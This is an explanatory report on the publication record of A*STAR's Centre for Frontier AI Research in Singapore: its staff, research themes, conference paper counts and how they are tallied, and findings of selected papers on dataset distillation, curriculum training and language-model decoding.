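# The Publication Record of Singapore's A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research

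## The centre, its research groups and its leading researchers

The A\*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR) is a government research centre in Singapore. Its staff do basic research in artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning, and publish mainly at the field's large international conferences. CFAR belongs to the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR), Singapore's lead public research agency, which works in fields from biomedicine to engineering. In a job advertisement, A\*STAR (2025) describes itself as a statutory board under the Ministry of Trade and Industry. A statutory board is a state body with its own management, outside the civil service.

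A\*STAR dates CFAR to 2022. Ivor Tsang, a machine-learning researcher, became director in January of that year, and A\*STAR held the official opening at a symposium on 7 December. The centre seems to be slightly older, though. On a page for prospective PhD students, A\*STAR describes CFAR as "formed in 2021", and the news archive in A\*STAR's *Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR)* goes back to October 2021. A\*STAR probably created the centre in late 2021 and spent much of the next year staffing it. In mid-2022 it was advertising research funds to attract recruits, who would work alongside people with "excellent research track records in top-tier AI conferences and journals".

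A\*STAR calls the centre's work "use-inspired basic research", a science-policy term that the political scientist Donald Stokes used in the 1990s for research that seeks fundamental understanding with a practical problem in view. His model was Louis Pasteur. At CFAR this mostly means developing general methods, such as ways to train a model on less data, that engineers elsewhere can then apply. According to A\*STAR's *Vision & Mission*, the centre's mission is partly to "attain and maintain local and international visibility", so A\*STAR also wants it to have a strong publication record. A\*STAR's job advertisement *Scientist, CFAR, IHPC* lists publishing at venues such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three largest general machine-learning conferences, as part of the job.

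The IHPC in that title is the Institute of High Performance Computing, another part of A\*STAR, and it has always overlapped with CFAR. An older official profile, A\*STAR's *Dr Joey Zhou*, describes CFAR's later deputy director as a group manager at IHPC but gives him a CFAR email address. In May 2026 A\*STAR (2026) still listed CFAR separately from its institutes, among its "National Centres". On 1 July 2026 A\*STAR merged IHPC with its Institute for Infocomm Research to form the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), and it now lists CFAR among the new institute's centres and programmes, with Tsang as research director. A search for CFAR's papers by affiliation will therefore probably involve several institutional names.

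### Research themes

A\*STAR opened the centre with three themes. Artificial General Intelligence meant AI that reasons more like a human and copes with new situations. Resilient & Safe AI concerned models that recover when new data differ from their training data, which matters for self-driving cars and automated diagnosis. Sustainable AI covered the computing power and data that models use, and applying AI to environmental problems. To support the last theme, A\*STAR's *Research Focus* cited an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that training one deep-learning model had emitted 626,000 pounds (about 284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide.

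The undated list in A\*STAR's *Fundamental AI* added Theory and Optimisation in AI, and AI for Science came later. The website menu on A\*STAR's May 2026 announcement, *27 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026*, still listed all five themes. By September, staff were using titles from a new set of four. The change seems to have happened in the same months as the merger, though website menus can be out of date. The table pairs old and new themes by subject, based on an inference from A\*STAR's descriptions.

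| Opening, December 2022 | Website, May 2026 | Current themes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial General Intelligence | Artificial General Intelligence | Agentic Super Intelligence |
| Resilient & Safe AI | Resilient & Safe AI | Ethical and Trustworthy AI |
| Sustainable AI | Sustainable AI | (none) |
| | Theory and Optimisation in AI | Optimisation in AI |
| | AI for Science | AI for Transdisciplinary Science |

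A*STAR describes Agentic Super Intelligence as work on autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, learn, collaborate and "amplify human expertise". The centre had already turned to agents under the old heading. A*STAR's *Research Pillars* explained general intelligence through agents and divided the work into four strands: reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), agentic workflows (linked steps that an agent plans and checks), generative models, and embodied AI (robots and other systems that learn by acting in physical surroundings).

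AI for Transdisciplinary Science aims to build models that help scientists in several disciplines understand and predict complex phenomena. Ethical and Trustworthy AI covers safety and transparency, as well as culture and fairness, which the 2022 description of Resilient & Safe AI did not mention. Optimisation in AI studies how to find the best values of many variables at once, the mathematical problem behind training neural networks. Sustainable AI has no successor by name, but its work continues in many of CFAR's 2026 papers, which are about using smaller training sets or running models with less computation.

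A\*STAR organises at least two of the themes into groups that contain teams. Its September 2026 announcement about a language-processing conference, *12 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2026*, lists Nancy Chen as group lead for Ethical and Trustworthy AI and Liu Zhengyuan as leader of its Ethical AI team. Yin Haiyan leads the Agentic AI team in Agentic Super Intelligence. The announcement lists no lead for either of the other two themes.

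### Leading researchers

CFAR's announcements of accepted papers begin with the staff involved and their titles, so they also serve as a dated record of who works there. The record is incomplete because each announcement leaves out researchers who had no paper at that conference.

**Ivor Tsang**, the director, came from the University of Technology Sydney and is also an adjunct professor at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU), according to his A*STAR profile, *Prof Ivor Tsang*. He is known for transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task to help with another. He also works on generative models, learning from scarce or wrong labels, and data with extremely large numbers of features. Since 2024 he has led a national project on trustworthy foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems.

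**Ong Yew Soon** is A\*STAR's chief AI scientist and an adviser to CFAR. He is also President's Chair Professor of Computer Science at NTU, according to a study of new foundations for AI by Ong, Cheung and colleagues. Much of his research is in evolutionary computation, where an algorithm randomly alters a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Some of this work solves many problems together so that progress on one speeds up the rest, and a paper he co-wrote for ICML 2026 examines how this sharing backfires when the problems have little in common. His other recent papers cover how to defend image-and-text models against doctored inputs and how to measure a neural network's uncertainty.

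**Joey Zhou** (Zhou Tianyi) takes a data-centred approach to efficiency and robustness. His most frequent topic is dataset distillation, also called condensation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that trains a model nearly as well. Zhou says on his website that he also holds a joint post at A\*STAR's Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, where he leads an "attack team" that makes deepfake videos to fool people and automatic detectors.

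Sources differ on Zhou's other posts. His website lists an adjunct position at the National University of Singapore, while *Dr. Joey Zhou*, a page from the neural-network conference IJCNN, where he is a programme chair, lists him at Singapore Management University and A\*STAR. He was still CFAR's deputy director in June 2026, when A\*STAR posted *3 Papers Accepted at IJCAI-ECAI 2026*. Since the merger, A\*STAR has listed him as head of IAIC's chapter for Applied AI Systems & Agents, which builds agents for fields such as healthcare and semiconductor manufacturing. It is unclear whether he is also still deputy director.

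**Atsushi Nitanda** is the group's theorist. His A*STAR profile, *Dr Atsushi Nitanda*, describes him as a principal scientist at both CFAR and IHPC who previously taught at the University of Tokyo and the Kyushu Institute of Technology. He studies the dynamics of training to explain why deep learning works as well as it does. One of his specialities is mean-field optimisation, which treats a network with a vast number of neurons as a single probability distribution and follows how training changes it. This is often easier than tracking each neuron. He was on the ICML 2026 staff list in May.

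**Cheston Tan** was also on that list, as senior principal scientist, for a paper on language models that play games against one another and improve by keeping a memory of past play. He now heads IAIC's Embodied AI & Robotics chapter. According to A*STAR's *Research Capabilities*, the chapter combines large-scale learning with touch and force sensing so that robots can handle tools and learn new skills. Like Zhou's, his current position at CFAR is uncertain.

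**Basura Fernando** works on models that reason about images and text together. One of his two papers in A\*STAR's *14 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2025* directs such a model's attention to the relevant part of a picture as it reasons. The other lets several parties train a shared model in a single exchange, without pooling their data. A\*STAR named him as a principal scientist in that list and in its *13 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26*, for a conference held in January 2026. He does not appear in the ICML, IJCAI and EMNLP lists of the following months, perhaps only because he had no paper at those meetings.

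**Nancy Chen** works on language models, focusing on the languages and societies of Asia. She co-authored six of the twelve EMNLP papers. These include a test of how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese, a large set of simulated conversations covering ten East and Southeast Asian regions, and an experiment on whether models that screen anonymised CVs infer an applicant's ethnicity or gender from details irrelevant to the job. She also works on making models reason in fewer words.

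### Staff and students

The announcements for ICML, IJCAI and EMNLP, posted between May and September 2026, list 26 different people as CFAR staff, from research engineers to the director and including Ong as adviser. CFAR probably had somewhat more staff over those months, since this count excludes people without papers. Staff also leave; A\*STAR listed Pan Yuangang as an early career investigator in June and as a former researcher in September.

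An older, undated list, A*STAR's *Our Team*, has nine investigators, two early career investigators and twelve adjunct members. It leaves out the scientists and engineers who rank below the investigators, and later announcements call two of the eleven investigators, Foo Chuan Sheng and Guo Qing, "former". The list does show how much the early centre relied on adjuncts, who made up more than half of the people on it.

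Students are harder to count. A\*STAR's *Affiliated PhD Students* describes a scheme in which doctoral students work with CFAR's experts on applied problems, but gives no number. The three 2026 announcements mark eleven different authors as current students, which is again a minimum. Zhou's website lists four scientists, two engineers and four PhD students in his group, along with about 30 interns and visiting scholars, which suggests that short-term visitors are much more numerous. A\*STAR funds some of the doctoral scholarships while a Singapore university awards the degree, so these students belong to two institutions from the start.

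Turnover among them is quick. The NeurIPS 2025 announcement listed Haotian Chi, first author of a paper on robot planning, as a current CFAR student. A*STAR's *28 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026* listed Chi, again first author of a paper, as a former student.

### How conference publishing works

In machine learning the conference paper is itself the publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews a journal article. Researchers submit a full paper, usually eight to ten pages with a long appendix, by a fixed deadline and get a decision within a few months. A journal can take a year or more. Researchers still use journals, often for longer or more finished work, but papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR usually count for more when they look for a job.

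Reviewing at these conferences is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Three or more reviewers score each paper, and the authors reply to their criticisms. Many reviewers have their own submissions in the same round. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the scores and replies and recommends a decision to the conference's programme chairs. Tsang is regularly an area chair at NeurIPS and ICML. The conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions. Reviewers often disagree, so the outcome for borderline papers depends partly on luck.

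ICML accepted more than 6,500 papers in 2026, according to Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026). One acceptance is therefore evidence of competent, original work, but only weak evidence that the work stands out. Conferences recognise a small share of accepted papers as spotlights and invite a smaller share to give talks, called orals. At NeurIPS 2025, about 3% of more than 21,000 submissions became spotlights and 0.3% became orals, according to the AI company InstaDeep's *NeurIPS 2025* (2025). Workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually review less strictly and accept more preliminary work.

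The first author listed on a paper has usually done most of the work and is often a student, while the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised or funded it. The order does not show what the others contributed. Some theoretical papers instead list authors alphabetically, as is customary in mathematics. A paper on fair division in CFAR's ICML 2026 list orders its six authors this way, from Choo to Teh, so CFAR's Poon Tze-Yang comes fifth.

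Authors list their affiliations beneath their names, and one person may list several. By convention, authors name the institution where they did the work, so someone who has since left CFAR can still properly list it. People with two current posts have more choice. Ong can list NTU, A\*STAR or both on a paper, and a database that sorts papers by institution will use whatever he listed.

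## How many papers CFAR publishes, and where

CFAR placed 49 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR combined in 2024, 48 in 2025 and 56 in 2026, according to A\*STAR's announcements of accepted papers. The current totals for 2026 are in A\*STAR CFAR's *News*. The latest is 11 papers at NeurIPS, announced on 6 October.

The table also includes the main conferences in neighbouring fields. CVPR, ICCV and ECCV are for computer vision, ACL and EMNLP for language processing, KDD for data mining, and AAAI and IJCAI for AI in general. ICCV meets in odd years and ECCV in even years, so they share a row. The figures for 2022 and 2023, and the one for IJCAI 2024, come from an old publications list and are much less reliable than the rest. A dash means the number of papers is unknown.

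| Conference | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2 | 2 | 26 | 14 | 11 |
| ICML | 1 | – | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| ICLR | 1 | 1 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| *These three together* | *4* | *3* | *49* | *48* | *56* |
| CVPR | 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| ICCV or ECCV | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| AAAI | 1 | 4 | – | 14 | 13 |
| IJCAI | 6 | – | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| KDD | 3 | – | – | 4 | 7 |
| ACL | 3 | – | – | 6 | 7 |
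| EMNLP | – | – | – | 3 | 12 |

Only 2025 and 2026 have a figure in every row, totaling 95 and 106 papers respectively. Smaller conferences add a few more, such as the three in A*STAR CFAR's *3 Papers Accepted at AAMAS 2025* and eight at AI4X in 2026. The table does not include journal articles.

The total for the big three conferences has stayed fairly steady, but the split between them has changed a lot. Papers at NeurIPS fell by more than half in two years, while papers at ICML nearly tripled. Computer vision papers also fell, from 19 at CVPR and ECCV in 2024 to 15 at CVPR and ICCV in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Language processing papers at ACL and EMNLP rose from 9 in 2025 to 19 in 2026.

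### The early years

The jump from 3 papers in 2023 to 49 in 2024 is mostly due to poor records. The early figures come from A*STAR's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an undated list of publications under the centre's three original themes. The table excludes three conference papers that appear twice in the list, and those labelled as workshop or symposium papers.

The list is nearly complete for the first half of 2024. It includes all 13 of CFAR's ICLR papers from that year, all 10 from ICML, all 10 in A\*STAR CFAR's *10 Papers Accepted at CVPR 2024* and eight of the nine in its *9 Papers Accepted at ECCV 2024*. It includes none of the 26 from NeurIPS that December, so A\*STAR probably stopped updating it in the autumn.

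The 2023 list seems incomplete. It has no conference papers by Ivor Tsang or Ong Yew Soon, though both have several in 2022 and 2024. Most of the year's entries belong to a handful of researchers, which suggests that some staff reported their papers and others didn't. The 2022 figures, by contrast, include too much. The list goes back to 2018, so it evidently includes work that people did before they joined. Even papers for ICLR 2022 were due in October 2021, when CFAR barely existed. A trend for the centre can therefore be measured only from 2024.

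### What A\*STAR counts as a paper

The totals include different kinds of paper. One of the 14 in A*STAR's NeurIPS 2025 announcement is a workshop paper on designing composite materials. Two in A*STAR CFAR's *13 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2024* are "Tiny Papers", a separate track for very short work. Two more, in A*STAR CFAR's *18 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2025* (2025), are on the journal track, where researchers can present articles already published in journals. Without these five, the yearly totals for the big three would be 47, 45 and 56.

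Outside the big three, the AAAI total for 2026 includes a software demonstration. The CVPR total, listed in A\*STAR CFAR's *6 Papers Accepted at CVPR 2026*, and the ACL total for the same year each include a paper in Findings, a companion publication for sound papers that missed the main programme. These cases make little difference overall, and A\*STAR labels each one in its lists.

A\*STAR counts some papers as CFAR's even when no author is on the centre's staff list. Having one current student as an author seems to be enough. An ICLR 2026 paper on measuring whether a language model has really forgotten some data has ten authors, none of them on that year's staff list. A\*STAR marks one as a current CFAR student and another as a former researcher. One of the AAAI-26 papers also has no listed staff, only a current student, three former students and a former researcher. At EMNLP 2026, A\*STAR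 counted a paper whose only marked author is a postdoc or visiting scientist.

### Revised totals

A\*STAR has raised at least four of its 2026 totals after posting them. It first posted the AAAI page on 2 December 2025 as A\*STAR CFAR's *12 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26* (2025), and the total is now 13. ICLR went from 16 to 17 and ICML from 27 to 28. The largest change was at ACL, where the page's title changed from A\*STAR CFAR's *4 Papers Accepted at ACL 2026* to *7 Papers Accepted at ACL 2026*.

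In all four cases, the change was that A\*STAR added Nancy Chen to the staff list, along with the papers Chen had co-authored, six in total. Four such omissions are unlikely to be clerical errors. More likely, Chen joined CFAR in the middle of 2026, perhaps in the reorganisation that merged A\*STAR's computing institutes that July, and A\*STAR then credited the centre with Chen's papers back to January. By August, A\*STAR CFAR's *2 Papers Accepted at ECCV 2026* listed Chen as a group lead. The news page still dates the ICML announcement 14 May, so a reader who finds "28 papers" there can't tell that the figure was added later.

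Two extra papers make little difference to a total of 56 at the big three, but Chen has a larger effect on the wider total. Chen is an author of 3 of the 7 ACL papers and 6 of the 12 EMNLP papers. Without those nine, CFAR would have had 10 papers at the two conferences in 2026, compared with 9 in A*STAR CFAR's *6 Papers Accepted at ACL 2025* (2025) and A*STAR CFAR's *3 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2025*. Chen and the group around them therefore account for nearly all of the growth in language processing papers.

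Chen is an author of at least 13 of the table's 106 papers for 2026. Without those 13, the count would be 93, slightly below the 95 for 2025. CFAR probably grew in 2026 mainly by absorbing people who were already publishing elsewhere in A\*STAR.

### Staff turnover and the fall at NeurIPS

CFAR had 12 fewer papers at NeurIPS in 2025 than in 2024. A\*STAR CFAR's *26 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2024* included 12 papers only because of seven staff members whom A\*STAR did not name in the 2025 announcement, though not all seven had left.

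Guo Qing, who worked on attacks against vision systems and had four of the twelve papers, had left. A\*STAR still listed Guo as a senior scientist in A\*STAR CFAR's *16 Papers Accepted at ICML 2025* (2025), posted that May, but as a former researcher in the NeurIPS announcement later that year. Zhang Mengmi, who had two papers, had become an adjunct member by May. Zhu Hongyuan, who had one, had probably left by then too, since Zhu co-authored one of the ICML 2025 papers but was not on A\*STAR's staff list.

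The remaining five papers came through Li Xiaoli, Chen Zhenghua, Lim Joo Hwee and Li Chen. All four were still on A\*STAR CFAR's staff lists for conferences in the summer or autumn of 2025. Lim and Li Chen are in *10 Papers Accepted at CVPR 2025*, Li Chen is also in *5 Papers Accepted at ICCV 2025*, and Li Xiaoli and Chen Zhenghua are in *4 Papers Accepted at KDD 2025*. NeurIPS papers were due in May, so these four were probably still at the centre but had no NeurIPS papers accepted. None of them is on the staff lists for 2026 conferences from AAAI to EMNLP, which suggests that they have since left or moved within A\*STAR.

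Departures and changes of post can therefore explain about seven of the twelve missing papers, and the other five may be due to chance. The rest of the centre had 14 papers in each year. That comparison slightly favours 2025, because the 2025 announcement names only people who had a paper that year.

When a researcher leaves, these totals also take a while to reflect it. Guo's projects with CFAR colleagues and students continued, so Guo is still an author of three NeurIPS 2025 papers and at least eight from 2026 conferences, and A\*STAR counts all eleven.

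### Who writes the papers

CFAR's longest list, for ICML 2026, has 28 papers. A\*STAR names 15 staff at the top, but none of them is first author of any of the papers. Eight papers have a first author whom A\*STAR marks as a current CFAR student, and five have one marked as a former student. The other fifteen have first authors with no marked connection to the centre.

CFAR staff probably had a senior role in about 17 of the 28 papers, usually shared with a professor elsewhere. Senior researchers in this field usually sign last, but listed staff do so on only five papers: Tsang on two, and Joey Zhou, Yin Haiyan and Ong on one each. On another twelve, a staff member is second to last, a place that often goes to a co-supervisor. Tsang has that place on five of them. The twelve exclude the fair-division paper, which lists its authors alphabetically.

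At the other end, eight papers have only one author with any marked CFAR connection, a staff member listed neither first nor last. Zhang Jie, Du Jiawei and Ong each account for two of these papers, and Zhou and Cheston Tan for one each. The author list doesn't show whether that person contributed the central idea or a few comments on a draft.

ICML 2026 is a somewhat extreme case. None of CFAR's papers there comes entirely from its own staff and students, while two of those in A*STAR CFAR's *17 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026* do. Staff are also first authors of two other ICLR papers, Feng Zeyu's on transferring a robot's skills to new conditions and Yao Yinghua's on steering image generators.

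The two most senior people, Tsang and Ong, are authors on much of the output. Of the 28 ICML 2026 papers, Tsang is on nine and Ong on four, including one they share, so 12 have at least one of them as an author. One or both were on 16 of 49 papers at the big three conferences in 2024, 21 of 48 in 2025, and 21 of 45 at ICLR and ICML in 2026.

Most of the pair's twelve ICML papers don't depend on them alone. Seven have at least one other listed staff member as an author, most often Yu Xingrui, and two more have a current student as first author. The other three depend on Ong alone, who also has a post at NTU, so a database might not credit them to A\*STAR.

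### Outside partners

The announcements don't give affiliations, but many of the co-authors are well-known professors. At least 10 of the 28 ICML papers have an author other than Ong who is a professor at NTU or the National University of Singapore (NUS). Bo An and Tianwei Zhang of NTU and Yang You of NUS have three papers each. Yi Yang of Zhejiang University in China is last author of two.

Some of these partnerships are long-standing. The eight lists for the big three from ICLR 2024 to ICML 2026 contain 142 papers, and a few outside names come up again and again:

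| Outside co-author | Institution | Papers | Usual CFAR partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianwei Zhang | NTU | 8 | Zhang Jie |
| Bryan Low | NUS | 7 | Foo Chuan Sheng |
| Taiji Suzuki | University of Tokyo | 7 | Atsushi Nitanda |
| Haishan Ye | Xi'an Jiaotong University | 7 | Ivor Tsang |

Each link depends mainly on one person at CFAR, so it could easily end if that person left. Low's link has continued so far even though Foo is no longer a researcher there, and Low's most recent ICML paper with the centre is with Nancy Chen.

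### Full and fractional counts

All the totals so far are full counts, in which any paper with at least one CFAR author counts as 1. In a fractional count, a paper with *n* authors, *k* of them from CFAR, counts as *k*/*n*.

Nitanda alone wrote a NeurIPS 2024 paper on the error from approximating an infinitely wide network with a finite one, so the paper scores 1 under both full and fractional counting. Six people wrote an ICML 2026 paper on whether Data Shapley, a method for valuing individual training examples, picks better data than chance. Only Chen is current CFAR staff, so the paper scores 1 under full counting and 1/6 under fractional counting. Another author, Jue Fan, is a former CFAR student, and counting Fan as well would raise the fractional score to 1/3.

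Applied to the whole ICML 2026 list, with only listed staff counting as CFAR's, the method turns 28 papers into about 6.3. Adding current students brings the figure to 7.9, and adding former students and researchers to 9.3. The staff-only count can also be made for the 2025 list and for A*STAR CFAR's *10 Papers Accepted at ICML 2024*:

| ICML | Full count | Fractional count, listed staff | Average staff share | Papers with staff as first author |
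|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 3.5 | 35% | 3 |
| 2025 | 16 | 4.2 | 26% | 1 |
| 2026 | 28 | 6.3 | 23% | 0 |

CFAR's output at ICML grew by 180% over the two years when papers are counted in full, but by only about 80% when they are counted fractionally. The centre is adding papers mostly by taking a smaller part in more of them. The average number of authors per paper rose from 5.1 to 6.9, while the average number of listed staff fell from 1.7 to 1.5. In 2026, 19 of the 28 papers had just one listed staff member.

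Fractional counting treats all authors as equal, though the first author has usually done far more than the fifth, and the staff-only version gives CFAR no credit for the students it trains. Despite these flaws, 6.3 is probably a better guide than 28 to how much of the ICML research CFAR's own staff did, while the full count better shows how many projects they contributed to.

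## What the main papers found

### Dataset distillation

ImageNet-1K, the standard research dataset for image classifiers, has about 1.28 million labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. Dataset distillation, Joey Zhou's most frequent topic, often shrinks a dataset like this to 10 to 100 synthetic images per class. Training many models on the same data, for example to compare network designs, then takes less compute.

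Two CFAR papers at NeurIPS 2024 tried to improve on SRe²L, a 2023 method from researchers elsewhere. SRe²L first trains a "teacher" network on all the real images. It then adjusts synthetic images until the teacher classifies them correctly and its internal activity has about the same mean and variance as for real images. Finally, the teacher gives each synthetic image a soft label, which is a probability for each class, such as 85% hammerhead and 10% tiger shark.

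SRe²L makes each image separately, so images of the same class tend to look alike. In *Diversity-Driven Synthesis*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that matching the variance keeps images different from one another, while matching the mean pulls them towards one typical example. They therefore gave the variance more weight. They also started from real photos instead of random noise and altered the teacher slightly for each batch of images.

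Random changes to the teacher cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, from 30.6% to 14.9% at 10 images per class. Du and colleagues instead changed the teacher so that its error rose on a small random sample of real images. Training has already brought the teacher's total error to a minimum, where the slopes of the error on the sample and on the remaining images cancel out. A small step that raises error on the sample therefore lowers it on the rest, and each batch reflects a different large part of the real data. This method reached 39.6% accuracy.

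On ImageNet-1K, ResNet-18, a small standard network, reached 37.9% accuracy with 10 of the new images per class, against 21.3% for SRe²L. With 100 per class, it reached 59.2%, against 52.8% for SRe²L. The changes to the teacher added less than 0.1% to the computation. Four of the five authors were at CFAR.

Soft labels take up a lot of space because training crops and distorts the images differently on every pass, and SRe²L stores new labels for each pass. Xiao and He (2024), in *Are Large-scale Soft Labels Necessary for Large-scale Dataset Distillation?*, reported that the labels take up more than 30 times as much space as the images. They argued that training needs so many labels because the images in a class are too similar. When they generated each class's images together, average similarity fell from 0.841 to 0.796, on a scale where 1 means identical. Real images score 0.695.

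They could then discard most of the labels at random, which worked as well as choosing them carefully. At 200 images per class, the labels shrank from 113 GB to 2.8 GB, and performance rose by 2.6%. But on the smaller Tiny-ImageNet set, at 50 images per class, keeping one label in 40 cut their method's accuracy from 48.8% to 38.4%, while SRe²L's fell to 29.8%. Both authors were at CFAR.

Others have since improved on the random pruning. *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026) replaces it with compact learned codes. At the smallest dataset size, the codes gave 33.7% accuracy with 40-fold compression, against 23.1% for random pruning with 30-fold compression. At the largest size, the two methods performed about equally.

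### Are synthetic images needed?

An obvious alternative is to keep a random subset of the real images and give them soft labels. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024), which came out a few months before the two CFAR papers, found that this performs about as well as SRe²L on ImageNet-1K.

Xiao and He returned to the question with two colleagues in a paper listed by A\*STAR for ICML 2026 as *Beyond Soft Labels*. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same training settings to compare synthetic images, random real images, and real images chosen by pruning, which ranks a whole dataset and keeps the most useful part. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-1K in percent, with the best of four pruning methods in the last column. Hard labels name only the correct class.

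| Labels | Images per class | Random real | Synthetic, Du and colleagues | Synthetic, Xiao and He | Pruned real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 10 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 34.6 | 41.5 |
| Soft | 50 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 58.5 |
| Soft | 100 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Hard | 10 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 12.2 |
| Hard | 50 | 20.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 31.1 |
| Hard | 100 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 39.0 |

With 50 or 100 images per class, randomly chosen real photos train a better classifier than images from either 2024 method, and they require no synthesis. Du and colleagues' images beat random ones only at 10 per class, and pruned images did better still. The hard-label rows are a harsh test because both teams designed their images for soft labels. In the fairer soft-label rows, the synthetic images still trail random ones by about two points at the larger sizes.

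Under the common settings, SRe²L also scores 33.5% at 10 images per class, which reduces the lead of Du and colleagues' 2024 work from 16.6 points to 4.4. Much of the original lead probably came from batch size, the number of images a network processes before each update. The original SRe²L experiments used batches of 1,024, while Du and colleagues used much smaller ones. For random real images, reducing the batch size from 1,024 to 128 alone raises accuracy from 23.6% to 35.8%.

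Xiao and He's work on labels remains more useful than either team's synthetic images. Soft labels seem to account for most of the accuracy, so shrinking them is still worthwhile. A network trained on pure noise with soft labels reached 0.5% accuracy, five times better than chance. Real images are more varied than synthetic ones, so by Xiao and He's argument, label pruning should work at least as well with them.

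Xiao and colleagues also proposed a method that needs no soft labels. It picks easy, typical real images and combines several into one picture, keeping each random crop during training within a single image. It reached 22.8% accuracy with 10 images per class and 45.5% with 100. That is the best hard-label result in their comparison, but well below the 61.2% for 100 random images per class with soft labels. The same network trained on all of ImageNet-1K gets about 70%. The method is therefore most useful when storage is tight or no teacher model is available. They concede that they designed parts of the method by trial and error. Two of the four authors were at CFAR.

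*SCORE* (2025), from outside the centre, also found that realistic images work better than synthetic ones. CFAR researchers still work on synthetic images, however. *DIVER*, another ICML 2026 paper, uses an image generator to make distilled images more realistic. It argues that synthetic data protects privacy, which is a reason to prefer such data even when real images train better models.

### Learning theory: starting with easy problems

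Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by letting it attempt problems and rewarding it only when the final answer is right. Starting with easy problems, a practice called a curriculum, seems to help. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines when it helps and by how much. Two of the seven authors, Dake Bu and Atsushi Nitanda, list CFAR as an affiliation. The paper is in the ICML 2026 list under a slightly different title.

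The analysis treats reasoning as a path through a tree. At each of *k* steps the model picks one of about *d* options, and then must decide to stop. If it initially gives every option a similar chance, it gets the whole path right about once in *d*^(*k*+1) attempts.

Without a curriculum, a correct first choice barely improves the chance of reward, because the model will probably make a mistake later. Detecting a difference of δ in success rates takes roughly 1/δ² attempts, so tiny differences take a very large number of attempts to detect. The paper shows that direct training needs at least about *d*^(2*k*+2) samples. With a curriculum, the model learns one step at a time. Each correct choice then raises the success rate by about 1/*d*, so each step takes about *d*² samples and the whole path takes about (*k*+1)*d*².

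With eight options per step, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the formulas give:

| Steps (*k*) | Direct training, at least | Curriculum, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.8 million | 256 |
| 4 | 1.07 billion | 320 |
| 5 | 68.7 billion | 384 |

Each extra step multiplies the requirement for direct training by 64, which is exponential growth. With a curriculum it adds only 64.

This was tested on a puzzle in which a model sees eight binary digits and must work out whether the sum of three of them is odd, without being told which three matter. Both curricula solved it with 76 samples, while direct training took 1,600,076. One curriculum lengthens the reasoning step by step, and the other gives the model most of the solution as a hint, then gradually shortens the hint.

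The comparison gives the curriculum an important advantage, because its grader checks answers to the intermediate problems, whereas direct training gets feedback only on the full problem. The lower bound also applies only to a plain form of gradient training. According to the paper, an algorithm that exploited the puzzle's structure could need far fewer samples.

The gains on realistic problems were much smaller. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on number puzzles, mathematics and block-stacking plans. The average success rate was 26.9% with direct training, 29.0% with lengthening steps and 28.5% with shrinking hints. In mathematics, shrinking hints did worse than direct training, at 33.8% against 36.3%. The theory gives a good reason why curricula can help, but the gains on the puzzle are a poor guide to the gains in practice.

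### Agents that plan together

Language models can write plans for robots, but the plans often violate physical limits or give two robots conflicting jobs. Chi, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked in *EvoCF* whether a planner would do better if it considered alternatives before acting. Five of the nine authors were at CFAR. The first author, former student Haotian Chi, lists only Jilin University in China as an affiliation.

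EvoCF records past attempts and turns failures into rules, for example that a robot must be holding an object before it can put it down. For a new task, a language model drafts a joint plan. The system then makes variants by swapping robots, adding or removing an action, or choosing a different object. It ranks the variants using the rules and similar past attempts, and the robots carry out the top-ranked one.

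EvoCF was tested in simulated apartments where several robots tidy objects and each sees only part of the scene. The ICLR 2026 workshop version reports a success rate 18% higher than that of the best existing planners. A simulator suits the approach because failures there do no damage and are easy to record. A real household robot would have to learn its rules from actual breakages, and it would often misidentify what had gone wrong from its sensor data. Checking many variants probably also takes more computation than writing one plan.

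### Faster language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a full run of the model. Speculative decoding speeds this up by using a small draft model to predict several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the predictions in one run and keeps those that pass, so the quality of the output stays the same.

If the large model accepts each guess with probability α, the draft model guesses γ tokens at a time, and one draft run costs a fraction *c* of a large run, the expected speedup is

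(1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + γ*c*)).

With five guesses and a draft model that takes 4% as long to run as the main model, an acceptance rate of 60% gives a speedup of about 2.0, and 80% gives about 3.1. The speedup therefore depends heavily on having a good draft model, which many popular open models lack.

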